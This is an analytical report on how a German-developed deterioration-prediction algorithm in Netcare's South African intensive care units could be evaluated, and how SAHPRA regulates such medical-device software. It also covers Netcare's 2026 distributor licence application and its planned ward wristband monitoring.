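An interrupted time series analysis improves on a simple before-and-after comparison by using many months of earlier data to estimate the existing trend. If mortality was already falling by half a percentage point a year and falls by a full point in the year after the launch, at most half of the drop is likely to come from the algorithm. A single start date helps because a sudden change on a known day is easier to distinguish from a slow trend. General wards that did not use the algorithm could serve as a check, since a change that also appears there must have another cause. But the method cannot separate the algorithm's effect from that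 of anything else that began in intensive care at about the same time, such as extra training on sepsis.

A stepped-wedge trial, the design used in SCREEN, would have been stronger and not much slower. If, for example, 40 units had been split into eight groups, with one group starting each month in random order, the last group would have started only seven months after the first. For most of that time, researchers could have compared units with and without the algorithm in the same month. A staggered start should have been technically easy because the algorithm ran inside a central record system.

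For a while during the pilot, some units had the algorithm and others did not. The pilot could still provide a modest controlled comparison if Netcare chose the pilot units at random and recorded the same outcomes in every unit. Netcare has not explained how it chose them. Hospitals more often pilot new tools in units with keen staff, who may get better results even without them.

Randomising units to have the algorithm or not for the whole trial gives the cleanest comparison, but it takes a surprising number of units. Randomising individual patients would be more efficient, but nurses who learn from warnings about one patient may treat the next one differently, which blurs the comparison. Patients in the same unit, meanwhile, share staff and routines, so their outcomes are somewhat alike and each extra patient adds less information. The standard correction is

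$$\text{patients needed} = N\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\,\rho\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients needed with individual randomisation, $m$ is the number of patients in each unit, and $\rho$ measures how alike the outcomes within a unit are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes in different units) to 1 (identical). Detecting a fall in mortality from 15% to 13% requires about 9,500 individually randomised patients. With 500 patients per unit and a $\rho$ of 0.01, a plausible value, the trial would need about six times as many, or 57,000 patients in 114 units. Running it for longer wouldn't help much, because it would still need at least 9,500 × 0.01 = 95 units, which may be more than Netcare has. Letting each unit spend half the trial with visible warnings and half with hidden ones would reduce the number considerably, because researchers could then also compare each unit with itself.

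### What the study could still measure

Even without a control group, a year of use across all of Netcare's intensive care units could resolve many of the doubts about the published test. Researchers could measure sensitivity and positive predictive value in ordinary patients, including those with incomplete records. They could also record the number of warnings per bed per day, how often staff responded, and how often a loose sensor left the algorithm without data. Treatment prompted by the warnings would distort the accuracy figures a little, but figures from thousands of unselected patients would still be far more informative than the published figures from 73.

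The study could also test Netcare's claim that the algorithm detects risk before anyone notices it. The records should show whether the first warning usually came before or after a doctor first ordered a blood culture, a lactate test or a new antibiotic. Orders are an imperfect sign of when staff became concerned, because a nurse may worry about a patient for hours before anyone orders a test.

To study deaths, Netcare could adapt a method from SCREEN. Critical Care Reviews describes how the same alert ran unseen on that trial's control wards, which identified the patients who would have had a warning. Netcare can run its algorithm on stored vital signs from before the launch and mark when warnings would have appeared. Researchers could then compare deaths among flagged patients before and after May 2025, excluding anyone whose records helped to build the model.

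Comparing only the flagged patients would make a real effect easier to detect. Suppose the algorithm flags 20% of patients and its warnings reduce deaths in that group from 30% to 27%, while 5% of the others die with or without the warnings. Overall mortality then falls only from 10% to 9.4%. A study comparing all patients would need about 76,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Comparing only flagged patients would require about 7,000, drawn from a total of about 35,000. Trends over time could still distort the result, as in any before-and-after comparison.

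Researchers could also measure the software's effect without relying on past data, using a method called regression discontinuity. If the software shows a warning only above a fixed cut-off, such as the 0.335 in the published test, patients just above and just below it are nearly identical, but only those above it get a warning. Researchers could take every patient's risk estimate at a set time, say 24 hours after admission, and check whether outcomes jump at the cut-off. This would give Netcare something close to a concurrent control group even if every unit used the software. The method needs many patients near the cut-off, and it measures the benefit only for borderline cases, some of whom will get a warning later anyway. It would not work if doctors see the risk estimate itself, because they would then see little difference between a patient at 0.33 and one at 0.34.

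## South African rules for medical software, 2016 to 2026

Even with a convincing study, Netcare would need a licence from SAHPRA to distribute the algorithm, because South African law treats software that monitors patients as a medical device and requires companies that distribute medical devices to be licensed. SAHPRA licenses the company and lists its devices, but it has apparently not begun to approve the devices themselves, so a licensed company can legally sell a device that SAHPRA has never evaluated.

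### When software counts as a medical device

The Medicines and Related Substances Act of 1965 defines a medical device mainly by what its manufacturer intends it to do. The Act lists software as a possible device, along with instruments, machines and implants, and qualifying purposes include diagnosing, monitoring and preventing disease. The definition excludes products that work mainly through a drug-like effect on the body.

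Whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for, so the same code can be a device in one product and not in another. A program that draws heart-rate curves for lectures is not a device, but it becomes one if its maker sells it for identifying patients who are deteriorating.

On 26 September 2025, SAHPRA published its main document on AI, *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (notice to industry MD08-2025/2026). It gives a model that forecasts the risk of patient deterioration as an example of an AI medical device. It also lists clinical decision support, so the rules apply even when a doctor makes the final decision. They apply whether the software runs by itself or inside a piece of equipment.

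### A licence for the company

Until June 2017, South Africa regulated only devices that emit radiation or use electromagnetism, according to Tomlinson's article *SAHPRA moves to regulate medical devices* for the health news service Spotlight. Amendments to the Act then extended control to all medical devices. Section 22C of the Act already provided for licences, but the government set out the requirements only when it published the device regulations in December 2016. Manufacturers and importers then had to apply by August 2017, and wholesalers by February 2018, according to SAHPRA's *Registration of Medical Devices and Call-up Plan* (2018).

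SAHPRA's *Medical Devices* describes three kinds of establishment licence. A manufacturer's licence covers making, packing, servicing, importing and exporting devices. A distributor's licence covers importing, exporting and distributing them, and a wholesaler's licence covers storing and delivering them. Companies that handle only the simplest products, such as plain bandages, don't need a licence.

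Applicants must list all their devices and describe the state of their quality management. They must also appoint an authorised representative, a person living in South Africa who is responsible for the company's compliance. The representative makes a legal declaration that the devices meet SAHPRA's Essential Principles of Safety and Performance, which cover design, risk management and labelling, among other things. The company itself therefore vouches that a device is safe and works, and SAHPRA can ask for the supporting documents.

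More than 2,500 companies have a licence, which lasts five years. The list of products can change during that time. SAHPRA issued separate notices in January 2026 on updating a product list and on amending a licence.

### Registration of products has apparently still not begun

Section 14 of the Act allows SAHPRA to require registration for any type or class of device. SAHPRA does this by publishing a "call-up" notice in the Government Gazette, which gives companies six months' warning. After that, they may not sell those devices unless SAHPRA has registered them. Until a call-up takes effect, selling unregistered devices is legal.

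In its 2018 draft plan, SAHPRA intended to immediately call up for registration all new devices above the lowest risk class. It would then work through the products already on sale, starting in July 2018 and setting deadlines up to June 2020. Contraceptives, long-term implants and devices containing medicines or animal tissue would be among the first. Under this plan, new prediction software in class B or higher would have needed registration years ago.

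None of this happened on schedule. SAHPRA confirmed in September 2025 that registration had not begun. *2025 Recap* (Richards, 2025), a review by the law firm ENS, found that SAHPRA had issued no call-up notices by November. In January 2026, *Medical Device Regulatory* (Motlogelwa, 2026), by a SAHPRA official, still described registration as "not started".

Device registration appears not to have begun since. SAHPRA's *Communication to industry* lists the regulator's notices up to mid-July 2026 and includes no device call-up. Any call-up published after that cannot take effect before January 2027 because of the six months' warning. In mid-November 2026, SAHPRA's website still described the registration process as being in development, although some of the page's text clearly dates from before April 2020.

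The regulator has made some progress. In May 2024 it invited companies to a voluntary trial run of registration. SAHPRA's *Expression of Interest for Medical Device Registration Voluntary Feasibility Study* (2024) describes the aim as validating the proposed process. SAHPRA wanted 32 products for HIV and tuberculosis, including diagnostic tests, condoms and X-ray devices. By October 2025 it had received 22 from 15 companies. It released its *Medical Devices Registration Feasibility Study report* (2026) on 31 March. A trial run with such products may show whether the paperwork is manageable, but SAHPRA can't learn much from it about reviewing an algorithm that predicts deterioration.

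The difference between the two systems is easiest to see side by side.

| | Establishment licence | Product registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what receives it | A company, with a list of its devices | An individual device or group of devices |
| What SAHPRA examines | The company's quality system and product list, with proof of approval abroad for riskier devices | A technical file on the device's safety and performance |
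| Status in late 2026 | In use since 2017 | Apparently not begun |

A pharmacy's licence similarly doesn't show that any particular medicine on its shelves works. The comparison is slightly unfair to SAHPRA, because medicines must also be registered and SAHPRA does ask for some evidence about riskier devices. Even if devices had to be registered, SAHPRA would not test them itself. Dimakatso Mathibe, who heads its device unit, told Tomlinson that accredited outside bodies would assess the products in the trial run and that SAHPRA would base its decisions on their reports.

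### What SAHPRA expects of AI devices

SAHPRA was not yet approving each algorithm when it published its September 2025 notice. It writes there that every AI device needs its authorisation before anyone makes it available to patients, but it acknowledges that registration has not begun and directs companies to the establishment licence. It also writes that manufacturers "must be prepared to submit" evidence about a device, which does not make clear how much of that evidence its staff read before they grant a licence.

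SAHPRA grades devices by risk, from class A (lowest) to class D (highest). The company proposes a class and gives its reasons, but SAHPRA makes the final decision. SAHPRA expects AI software to fall into class C or D if it directly influences clinical decisions and a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient. A company that wanted to put deterioration software in class B would have to explain why a missed warning could not cause serious harm.

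The boundary between classes B and C matters because companies need proof of approval abroad only for classes C and D. In 2018, importers of class B devices needed a certificate showing that the product was legally on sale in its country of origin, which is a weaker check. Companies therefore have a reason to argue for class B, so it is sensible for SAHPRA to make the final decision.

The manufacturer must also have a quality management system that meets ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device companies. The standard covers matters such as who checks a design, how the company records changes and how it handles complaints. For software, SAHPRA expects the system to cover data management and model training where relevant. A company that follows these procedures can still produce an algorithm that predicts poorly, but it should be able to trace what went wrong.

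The South African company that imports or distributes the device is also coming under this standard. According to Richards, since June 2025 manufacturers and importers renewing a licence have needed a certificate in the name of the South African company and for the same address, so a foreign manufacturer's certificate is not enough. Companies still working towards certification can show an agreement with a certifying body instead. The requirement is due to cover all manufacturers and importers, including new applicants, by April 2028.

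The evidence about the algorithm itself belongs in a technical file, which describes the software's purpose, logic, inputs and outputs, the risks its makers identified, how they tested it and how they protect it from tampering. SAHPRA asks for performance figures from validation data, and elsewhere in the notice it calls for independent test datasets and results for different groups of patients. If the makers cannot fully explain how a neural network reaches its estimates, they should clearly communicate its sensitivity, specificity and error rates and train its users.

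SAHPRA also wants to know whether an algorithm trained on foreign data works equally well in South African patients. This is worth asking of any imported model. The American results of the Charité's sepsis network, for example, were a very poor guide to its accuracy in Berlin. Data from South Africa may not represent the whole country either, since intensive care patients in public hospitals can be much younger than Netcare's.

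An application can proceed despite a gap in the local evidence, but SAHPRA requires the company to justify the gap and reduce the risk, for example through a warning on the label or a duty to collect data after launch.

### Accuracy or better outcomes?

A few weeks before the AI notice, SAHPRA published its more general *Guidelines on Clinical Evaluation of Medical Devices* (2025), which apply to software as well as physical devices. Manufacturers first collect the relevant evidence, then judge the quality of each source, and then decide whether the evidence as a whole is enough to support their claims. If it is not, they must find or produce more.

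Manufacturers may use published research, records from ordinary use and their own studies, including evidence on comparable devices. Anecdotes and opinions without supporting data don't count. The guideline also requires copies of full papers, because abstracts may leave out details that evaluators need to judge the methods. The abstract of TCC's study leaves out such details. The manufacturer chooses the evaluators and must be able to justify the choice by their qualifications and experience. Evaluators should understand the technology, research methods and the medical condition concerned.

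SAHPRA's two documents differ, though, on what clinical evaluation should show. In the AI notice, SAHPRA expects it to confirm that devices "improve patient outcomes under real-world conditions". In the clinical evaluation guideline, SAHPRA asks for evidence of "safety, clinical performance and/or effectiveness". Clinical performance means that a device achieves the purpose its manufacturer claims for it, and effectiveness means that it produces a meaningful result for patients.

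Under the guideline, a good accuracy study might be enough if a company claims only that its software estimates the risk of deterioration. If the company claims that the software saves lives, it needs evidence about deaths. A strict reading of the AI notice would require evidence of better outcomes in both cases. Such evidence is hard to get, as the trials of sepsis alerts show, so SAHPRA may well accept less in practice.

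### Relying on another regulator's review

For a class C or D device, SAHPRA asks for proof of approval in Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan or the United States. It also accepts prequalification by the World Health Organization. In 2018, before the AI notice, SAHPRA already described approval in one of these places as a condition for importing such devices.

Regulators call this approach reliance. One authority gives significant weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline*, dated 5 November 2025, describes four ways of doing this.

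| Method | What SAHPRA does |
|---|---|
| Abridged review | Reviews part of the file, such as points specific to South Africa |
| Recognition | Accepts a decision or audit by another authority or trusted body |
| Work sharing | Divides the assessment with other regulators |
| Verification | Checks that the product is the same one the other regulator approved |

SAHPRA uses verification to list a device on an establishment licence. For classes C and D, it checks the company's product information to make sure the device is the same as the one approved abroad. It does not repeat the foreign regulator's analysis or recalculate the device's sensitivity.

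Verifying that a product is the same as the one already assessed is harder for software than for a scalpel. Suppose a European body has assessed version 2 of an algorithm, and the company wants to list version 3, which it has retrained on more patients. The two versions may have the same name, inputs and screen, but their weights and some of their predictions differ. SAHPRA would need to compare at least the software version and the intended purpose.

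It is less clear what happens to a device with no approval abroad. In the November text, SAHPRA sends it to "the full evaluation route", but it is hard to see how that route would work for a device on a company's licence while registration has not begun. The AI notice requires foreign approval for classes C and D and describes no alternative. Under the notice, SAHPRA may also ask for more than foreign approval to make sure that a device suits local conditions.

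The current version, SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2026), is dated 25 February and has a new number, SAHPGL-MD-22. It covers the same kinds of decision, including licensing, registration and clinical trials, though the details may have changed since November.

### What approval means in the EU and the US

The value of reliance depends on what the foreign regulator examined. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. A notified body must review this software before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark and sell it. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities designate to assess devices.

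Earlier European rules let manufacturers certify much of this software themselves, and some of those products may remain on sale until the end of 2028. SAHPRA asks for a CE mark under the newer rules, which should exclude most self-certified software. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also sets requirements for AI in such devices, including on training data and human oversight, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025.

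In the United States, the FDA reviews many moderate-risk devices by comparing them with a product already on the market. US law exempts some decision support software from device rules if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which is difficult with a neural network. TREWS went through the FDA's review as a device. If SAHPRA relied on a clearance like that one, it would know that another regulator had checked the device's accuracy, but not whether the device saved lives.

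### Duties after launch

A licence holder must keep monitoring a device once hospitals are using it. SAHPRA suggests that manufacturers check samples of an algorithm's predictions against what happened to the patients, track outcomes and record cases where clinicians overrode the software. The algorithm's accuracy can change if, for example, a hospital buys monitors that measure breathing differently or starts admitting a different mix of patients.

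If the algorithm's sensitivity fell from 85% to 75%, a hospital would need to check about 110 patients who deteriorated to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If one patient in ten deteriorates, that means following about 1,100 patients. A large hospital group could follow that many in a reasonable time, but a single small unit might need years.

Companies must also report incidents in which a device harmed someone or could have done so, such as a wrong result that delayed treatment. SAHPRA wants manufacturers to encourage reports of erratic behaviour even if nobody has been hurt. However, the most serious error in prediction software, giving no warning before a patient collapses, is easy to overlook because patients in intensive care sometimes collapse anyway. Routine checks of the predictions are therefore more useful here than waiting for complaints.

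A company that acts to reduce a risk from devices already in use, for instance by correcting faulty software, may also have to file a field safety report. SAHPRA's *Contact Details for Guideline No. SAHPGL-MD-03 Medical Device vigilance* (2026), issued in June, lists where licence holders should send these reports. The detailed rules are still changing. SAHPRA's *Documents for Comments* includes a draft guideline on field safety actions, open for comment until 12 December 2026, and another on recalls, open until 5 January 2027.

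SAHPRA advises companies to lock the algorithm's version at licensing and to change it only through a controlled process. They can make small security fixes under their own quality system, but must tell SAHPRA about changes that may affect performance or safety. Major updates will probably need a review. Retraining a model would normally count as a change of this kind, and so might setting a new alarm threshold, even though that doesn't alter the model's weights.

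The FDA has a more flexible system, in which a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. SAHPRA has no formal equivalent yet, but it tells companies that expect to update an algorithm to prepare such a plan and have it approved.

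### Is the light approach good enough?

The best argument for relying on foreign approvals is the number of devices SAHPRA would otherwise have to review. Mathibe told Tomlinson that South Africa uses more than 200,000 medical devices. If each reviewer finished one a week, or 50 a year, 100 reviewers would need 40 years to review them all. SAHPRA has acknowledged that it lacks capacity, particularly for medical devices. As Deneys point out, relying on foreign approvals lets companies supply devices without overloading the regulator with applications.

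Stricter rules can also reduce patients' access to useful products. Mathibe said some companies had left the market voluntarily as requirements increased. SAHPRA delayed the ISO 13485 requirement partly because South Africa had too few accredited bodies to issue certificates. There are now six, so that reason for delay is less persuasive.

Critics object that the public wrongly assumes SAHPRA has assessed the devices. Kirsten de Klerk, who chairs the patient group SA Diabetes Advocacy, said that people had told her about life-threatening situations after continuous glucose monitors gave wrong readings. Tomlinson concludes that devices remain "mostly unregulated". That goes somewhat too far, given the licences, quality standard and foreign approvals, but SAHPRA does not generally assess the devices.

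De Klerk's examples are anecdotes and don't show how common the problem is. Still, people with diabetes use these monitors to decide how much insulin to take, so the monitors presumably belong to a class that requires foreign approval. If unreliable ones are on sale anyway, SAHPRA may need to enforce its existing rules better as well as introduce registration.

The regulator can suspend or revoke a licence, but it cannot fine a company directly and has to go to court, as allAfrica reported in March 2026. The Act also requires the health minister to make regulations on how companies market devices, but no minister has issued any. Without them, a company that exaggerates what its algorithm can do faces less specific control.

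The approach is also hard on local developers. Deneys argues that they have to get their riskier devices approved overseas before they can sell them in South Africa. The developer of an algorithm built on South African records for South African hospitals could have to pay for a review by people who know much less about those hospitals than SAHPRA does.

Reliance suits a device that works the same way everywhere, such as a heart valve, because a second review of the same engineering data would add little. It is less suitable for prediction software, whose accuracy depends on the patients and whose benefit depends on how staff respond. SAHPRA could address much of this problem without starting full registration, by requiring a test in local hospitals before it lists such software and by publishing the results.

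## The application and what approval would mean, August to December 2026

Netcare has applied for permission to distribute a product, although some of the August coverage suggested something broader. ITWeb called it an application "to license an AI-powered clinical algorithm". Bizcommunity's *Netcare to bring risk-detecting German-developed AI tech to SA* implied that the technology had not yet arrived, although Netcare's intensive care units had been using it for more than a year.

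Netcare's own wording made it easy to confuse licensing the algorithm with licensing the company. Netcare first wrote that the algorithm was going to SAHPRA "for licensing approval", and explained only two paragraphs later that the company was applying to become the algorithm's distributor. The second description fits the law better, because the licence goes to the company, though the algorithm would have to appear on the company's product list.

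SAHPRA's level of scrutiny depends on the product's risk class, intended purpose and status in Europe. In August, Netcare did not state the risk class or European status, or give a product name or version number that outsiders could use to look them up.

### Which TCC product is it?

TCC has described several products that could be the one in the application, and none of them is an exact match.

| | What it predicts | Inputs | Last known status |
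|---|---|---|---|
| Netcare's algorithm | Deterioration from any cause, 8 to 10 hours ahead | Four vital signs | In Netcare's intensive care units from May 2025 |
| Algorithm piloted with Telekom | Sepsis, about 10 hours ahead | The usual vital signs | In two hospitals in April 2023 |
| SepsisPredict | Presumably sepsis | Not known | Listed as on the EU market in March 2025 |
| Early Deterioration Service | Presumably deterioration | Not known | Planned in mid-2026 |

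The pilot with Telekom looks most similar. According to T-Systems' *Preventing blood poisoning with artificial intelligence* (2023), hospitals needed to record only the usual vital signs, and a dashboard showed doctors each patient's risk of sepsis. SepsisPredict may well be a later name for the same product.

However, the dates make it unlikely that the pilot used the network from the published study. Thiele and colleagues extracted Netcare's records on 5 February 2023, and two months later T-Systems was already describing TCC's algorithm as ready for the market. Two months would have been very little time to clean the data, train a network, build a dashboard and install it in two hospitals, so the pilot's algorithm was probably trained on other patients' records. TCC may have retrained the same software on Netcare's records afterwards, but that version would have different weights.

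The Early Deterioration Service has a more fitting name. TCC writes on its home page that the service will "in the future" help to flag patients whose condition changes significantly, and calls it a score on its product page. The future tense is odd for something Netcare switched on in 2025, but it may apply only to TCC's own telemedicine platform, since Netcare runs its algorithm inside CareOn. A separate list of TCC models includes Sepsis Predict and models for acute kidney injury, delirium and length of stay, but none for general deterioration.

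The name matters because a European approval covers a particular product for a particular intended purpose. A TCC certificate for predicting sepsis in patients with suspected infection, for example, would not cover warnings about heart failure. TCC therefore has an awkward choice between general deterioration and sepsis. The published test supports general deterioration, at least weakly, and Thiele and colleagues advise using their algorithm to flag high-risk patients rather than to suggest a diagnosis. Sepsis might match an existing European product better, but the researchers had not tested the network on it.

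It would also help to know whether the algorithm changes while hospitals use it. Christian Storm, TCC's chief executive, said in the T-Systems announcement that it was "constantly learning". Taken literally, that would conflict with SAHPRA's advice to lock the version when a company gets its licence. He probably meant that TCC retrains the model from time to time, but the application should make this clear.

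### The European certificate

TCC seems to have been close to getting a certificate from a notified body for its sepsis algorithm, but it is not clear whether TCC got it.

Tech.eu's *TCC transforms ICU healthcare delivery with €20M raise* (November 2024) reported that an algorithm for predicting sepsis "with 80 per cent probability" was about to be approved as a medical product. T-Systems had called TCC's algorithm ready for the market 19 months earlier. The 80% could be a sensitivity, a positive predictive value or a rounded AUC, and these would mean very different things for a nurse answering the alarms.

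Beudamed, an unofficial copy of the EU's device database, lists SepsisPredict as class IIa software on the market in an entry last updated on 26 March 2025. The entry gives no certificate or notified body, although a class IIa device needs both.

The most likely explanation is that the record is incomplete. Using the official database became compulsory only in May 2026, so the original entry may have been incomplete, or the copy may have left something out. TCC might also have created the entry while it was waiting for the certificate. The entry is much too weak as evidence to show that TCC sold the software without a certificate. A certificate number from TCC, or a current entry in the official database, would settle the question.

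TCC probably needed the certificate, because the older, more lenient rules now apply only to products whose makers had declared them compliant by May 2021. TCC launched in 2022, according to Tech.eu, and the database entry cites the newer regulation.

Arguing for the lowest class, which needs no notified body, would also be difficult. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a court in Hamburg, where TCC's analytics company is based, put telemedicine software in class IIa in June 2024. The court held that influencing the diagnostic process was enough, and it rejected a narrow reading of the rules because they aim to give patients a high level of protection. A program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis influences diagnosis at least as much as one that passes questionnaires and photographs to a doctor.

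TCC's product page marks one module, for video calls and consultations between hospitals, as "pending approval". The Predict module, which supports decisions about conditions such as sepsis, has no such note. That might mean Predict is already approved, but the page lists no device class or CE mark.

Netcare gives the manufacturer's name as TCC Clinical Solutions GmbH, but the database entry lists TCC GmbH. These may be one company that changed its name, or two companies in the same group. A certificate belongs to a specific legal manufacturer, so SAHPRA would have to establish which company is the product's legal manufacturer.

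### Class B or class C

If SAHPRA puts the algorithm in class C or D, Netcare needs proof of approval in Europe or another recognised jurisdiction, but it might not need this for class B.

TCC could reasonably argue for class B because the bedside monitors still sound their own alarms and staff still watch the patient. If the algorithm misses a deterioration, the patient is, in theory, no worse off than in a unit without it. TCC could also point to Europe's class IIa, which is the second lowest of four classes, as B is in South Africa.

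The theory assumes that staff behave the same with the algorithm as without it. A tired nurse with two patients may check the unflagged one less often, and in the published test the network failed to flag 5 of the 34 patients who deteriorated. Netcare's publicity also makes class B harder to defend. According to Netcare, Richard Friedland said in 2025 that the algorithm would let doctors start "potentially lifesaving treatment much earlier" and that up to 20% of patients die once sepsis is showing symptoms. If an early warning can save a life, missing one can presumably contribute to a death, which points to class C or higher under SAHPRA's notice on AI.

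The class and the certificate together give four possibilities.

| | European certificate for this version and purpose | No such certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Class B | Listing should be fairly simple | Possible, but Netcare may have to prove that the product is legally on sale in Germany |
| Class C or D | SAHPRA checks that it is the same product | No clear way to list it while registration has not begun |

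A class B classification would not spare Netcare the need for a European certificate if SAHPRA still applies its 2018 rule that imported class B devices must be legally on sale in their country of origin. A class IIa product from Germany needs that certificate to be sold there.

Netcare says that evidence from its own trial supports the application. SAHPRA wants this kind of local evidence for AI devices, but class C or D devices also need foreign approval. The application could therefore stall if the paperwork from Germany were missing, even if the local trial went well.

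### The approval Netcare mentioned in 2025

When Netcare wrote in 2025 that it had SAHPRA's approval, it most likely meant permission for the clinical trial. That would explain why it still needed a distributor's licence in 2026.

The August release reads as though the algorithm is getting its first licence, and Netcare has mentioned no earlier distributor. If a different South African company already had a licence that covered the algorithm, Netcare would now be applying to take over as distributor, and SAHPRA would already have dealt with the product's class and, if necessary, its foreign approval.

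SAHPRA may also have told Netcare in an informal letter that it had no objection to the software running inside the group's own record system. A press officer could easily have described such a letter as "approval". Unless the letter covered only intensive care, this explanation is harder to reconcile with the 2026 application, because Netcare still speaks only of using the algorithm in its own hospitals.

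The difference matters in practice because permission for a trial alone would normally have ended with the trial, and Netcare referred to the study in the past tense in August 2026. Netcare has not said whether its units switched the algorithm off while waiting for the licence. Publishing SAHPRA's 2025 letter would resolve most of these questions.

### Netcare's many roles

Netcare supplied the patient records for the algorithm, employed several of the researchers, ran the trial in its own units and described the trial as a success. It now wants to distribute the algorithm, and the only customers it has mentioned are its own hospitals.

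Netcare's management was closely involved from the beginning. According to the contributions listed in the study by Thiele and colleagues, Reitze Rodseth helped conceive the research, Rodseth and Storm worked on the first draft, and Friedland, the group's chief executive, provided resources and administered the project. The journal received the paper on 18 October 2024, and less than three weeks later Tech.eu reported that TCC had raised €20 million, mainly to develop algorithms that predict deterioration. Besides disclosing the authors' employers, the paper should have noted that one author had co-founded a company that was raising money to develop this kind of software.

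The two companies also depend on each other, so a poor result in Netcare's trial would have hurt both. In late 2024, TCC covered more than 3,000 beds worldwide, only 300 of them in Germany. Netcare, with 44 hospitals and about 1,000 intensive care beds, was the only foreign customer Tech.eu named, and was probably TCC's largest customer by far.

Netcare has changed its account of who developed the algorithm. In 2025, it credited researchers from seven institutions, including itself, the Charité and two American universities. In 2026, it credited TCC's scientists and listed itself among those who tested the algorithm. Both may be fair descriptions of a long collaboration. The newer account suits the application better because it presents TCC as the manufacturer and Netcare as a distributor with less responsibility for the design. It also makes Netcare seem more independent of the development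 than it was.

Having one organisation in so many roles has an advantage. Netcare would see every warning, missed deterioration and patient outcome in its own records, so it could notice a drop in accuracy sooner than almost anyone else. An ordinary distributor learns about faults only when a customer complains. Netcare would also have a reason to fix a bad algorithm, because it would waste staff time and harm Netcare's own patients.

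Nobody but Netcare would see the same data. Netcare promised in 2025 that no personal data would leave its own computer systems, whereas during the pilot with Telekom, patients' vital signs were analysed in Telekom's cloud. Keeping the data in-house is better for privacy, but it means that TCC can check the algorithm's accuracy only with Netcare's help. If most of the warnings were false, Netcare would have to discover this, tell the manufacturer and report any harm to SAHPRA, despite having told the public for years that the tool made care safer.

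An ethics committee at the Charité approved the original research and waived the need for patients' consent because Thiele and colleagues used existing, anonymised records. They date the approval to 16 August 2020 in one place and 2022 in another, but its reference number ends in 22, so the later year is probably right. The Charité was a partner in the analysis, and approval by a partner's own committee is normal for university research. Thiele and colleagues mention no South African committee, though all the records came from South African hospitals. Netcare reported ethics approval for the live study without naming the committee.

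A licence would bring other checks. However, the authorised representative who vouches for the device would act for Netcare, and the outside body that certifies Netcare's quality management would not test the algorithm's predictions.

An analysis by people who work for neither company would be a more useful safeguard. Netcare could give a university team an anonymised extract showing the time of every warning and what happened to each patient, including those who deteriorated without a warning, and the team could publish the results whatever they were. This should be feasible, since Netcare has prepared anonymised records for researchers once, and it would cost little compared with the R670 million Netcare spent on CareOn.

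### No reported decision by early December

By 5 December 2026, four months after the announcement, there appeared to be no public report that SAHPRA had granted or refused the licence. It is hard to tell whether the process is slow, because SAHPRA's period of 10 to 12 weeks for trial applications does not apply to a distributor's licence, and the August accounts differ on whether Netcare had already filed.

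Netcare published its annual results on 23 November, and eNCA's coverage did not mention the algorithm. A short business report would be unlikely to mention a pending licence, so the omission is little evidence of how the application is going. If the decision comes in 2027, Melanie Da Costa will have replaced the chief executive who co-wrote the study.

SAHPRA could also have made a decision without the public knowing. Nothing obliges Netcare to announce a licence, although it publicised the application and would probably publicise a success. A refusal might stay private. It would also be easy to misread as a judgement on the algorithm's performance, since SAHPRA could refuse the application over a missing German certificate even if the algorithm worked well.

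If SAHPRA grants the licence, Netcare could use the algorithm routinely and would no longer need to label it as a device for research only. If SAHPRA authorised the study and it ended before August, the final trial report was due by early September. Regular trial reports would stop once the algorithm was an ordinary licensed product. SAHPRA would then hear mainly about incidents that Netcare or TCC had recognised as the software's fault, while the software monitored more patients.

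## Planned use on general wards and after discharge

Netcare and TCC described further models while the application for the first algorithm was still pending. Reitze Rodseth said in the August 2026 release that the partners were turning to models that predict kidney failure and breathing trouble serious enough to need a ventilator. These would cover patients in hospital and, "if necessary", after they go home. Christian Storm mentioned another that would estimate how likely a patient is to return to critical care. Netcare gave no dates and did not describe the data behind these models. TCC already lists a model for acute kidney injury, so that one may be further along.

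### Wristbands for about 6,000 beds

Nurses on Netcare's general wards check vital signs four to six times a day, and each check takes about ten minutes. Richard Friedland estimated that this leaves patients unmonitored 96% of the time, Medical Brief reported. In November 2025 Netcare announced that it would give wristbands to all general ward patients, starting with a large pilot at one hospital (Moyo, 2025, *Wearable wristbands to monitor patients in Netcare wards*). The wristbands record heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation and blood pressure day and night. Their maker, Corsano Health (2025), described a phased rollout to about 6,000 beds, with predictive algorithms and early-warning alerts. The pilot was due to start in early 2026, and the plan includes maternity and psychiatric wards.

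Neither company said that TCC's algorithm would run on the wristband data, and Netcare's August release does not mention the wristbands. But the wristbands measure all four of the algorithm's inputs and send data to the same record system, so they are the obvious way to bring the algorithm to the wards.

There is a good case for watching ward patients more closely. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, a trial protocol, cites a European study of surgical patients in which 73% of those who died in hospital were never admitted to intensive care. An alert may also be more useful on a ward than in intensive care, where nurses already watch the monitors.

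### How accurate the sensors are

Chris Mathew, a Netcare executive, told TechCentral that the wristband stands out for measuring blood pressure without a cuff, by shining light into the skin. In an independent test, it performed worst on blood pressure. *Continuous monitoring of critically ill patients using photoplethysmography* (Rosinhas, Malheiro and colleagues, 2025) compared one Corsano model, the CardioWatch 287-2B, with the standard monitors on 19 intensive care patients in Porto.

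| | Average difference | Range containing 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, beats per minute | −1.7 | −14.9 to 11.3 |
| Oxygen saturation, percentage points | 0.2 | −7.0 to 7.4 |
| Temperature, °C | 0.6 | −1.1 to 2.5 |
| Systolic pressure, mmHg | −11.3 | −61.4 to 38.9 |

Rosinhas and colleagues judged the device good for measuring heart rate but unsuitable for measuring blood pressure. If the differences follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten systolic readings were off by more than 30 mmHg. Errors that large are a serious problem for an algorithm that uses systolic pressure to predict a score with a cut-off at 100 mmHg.

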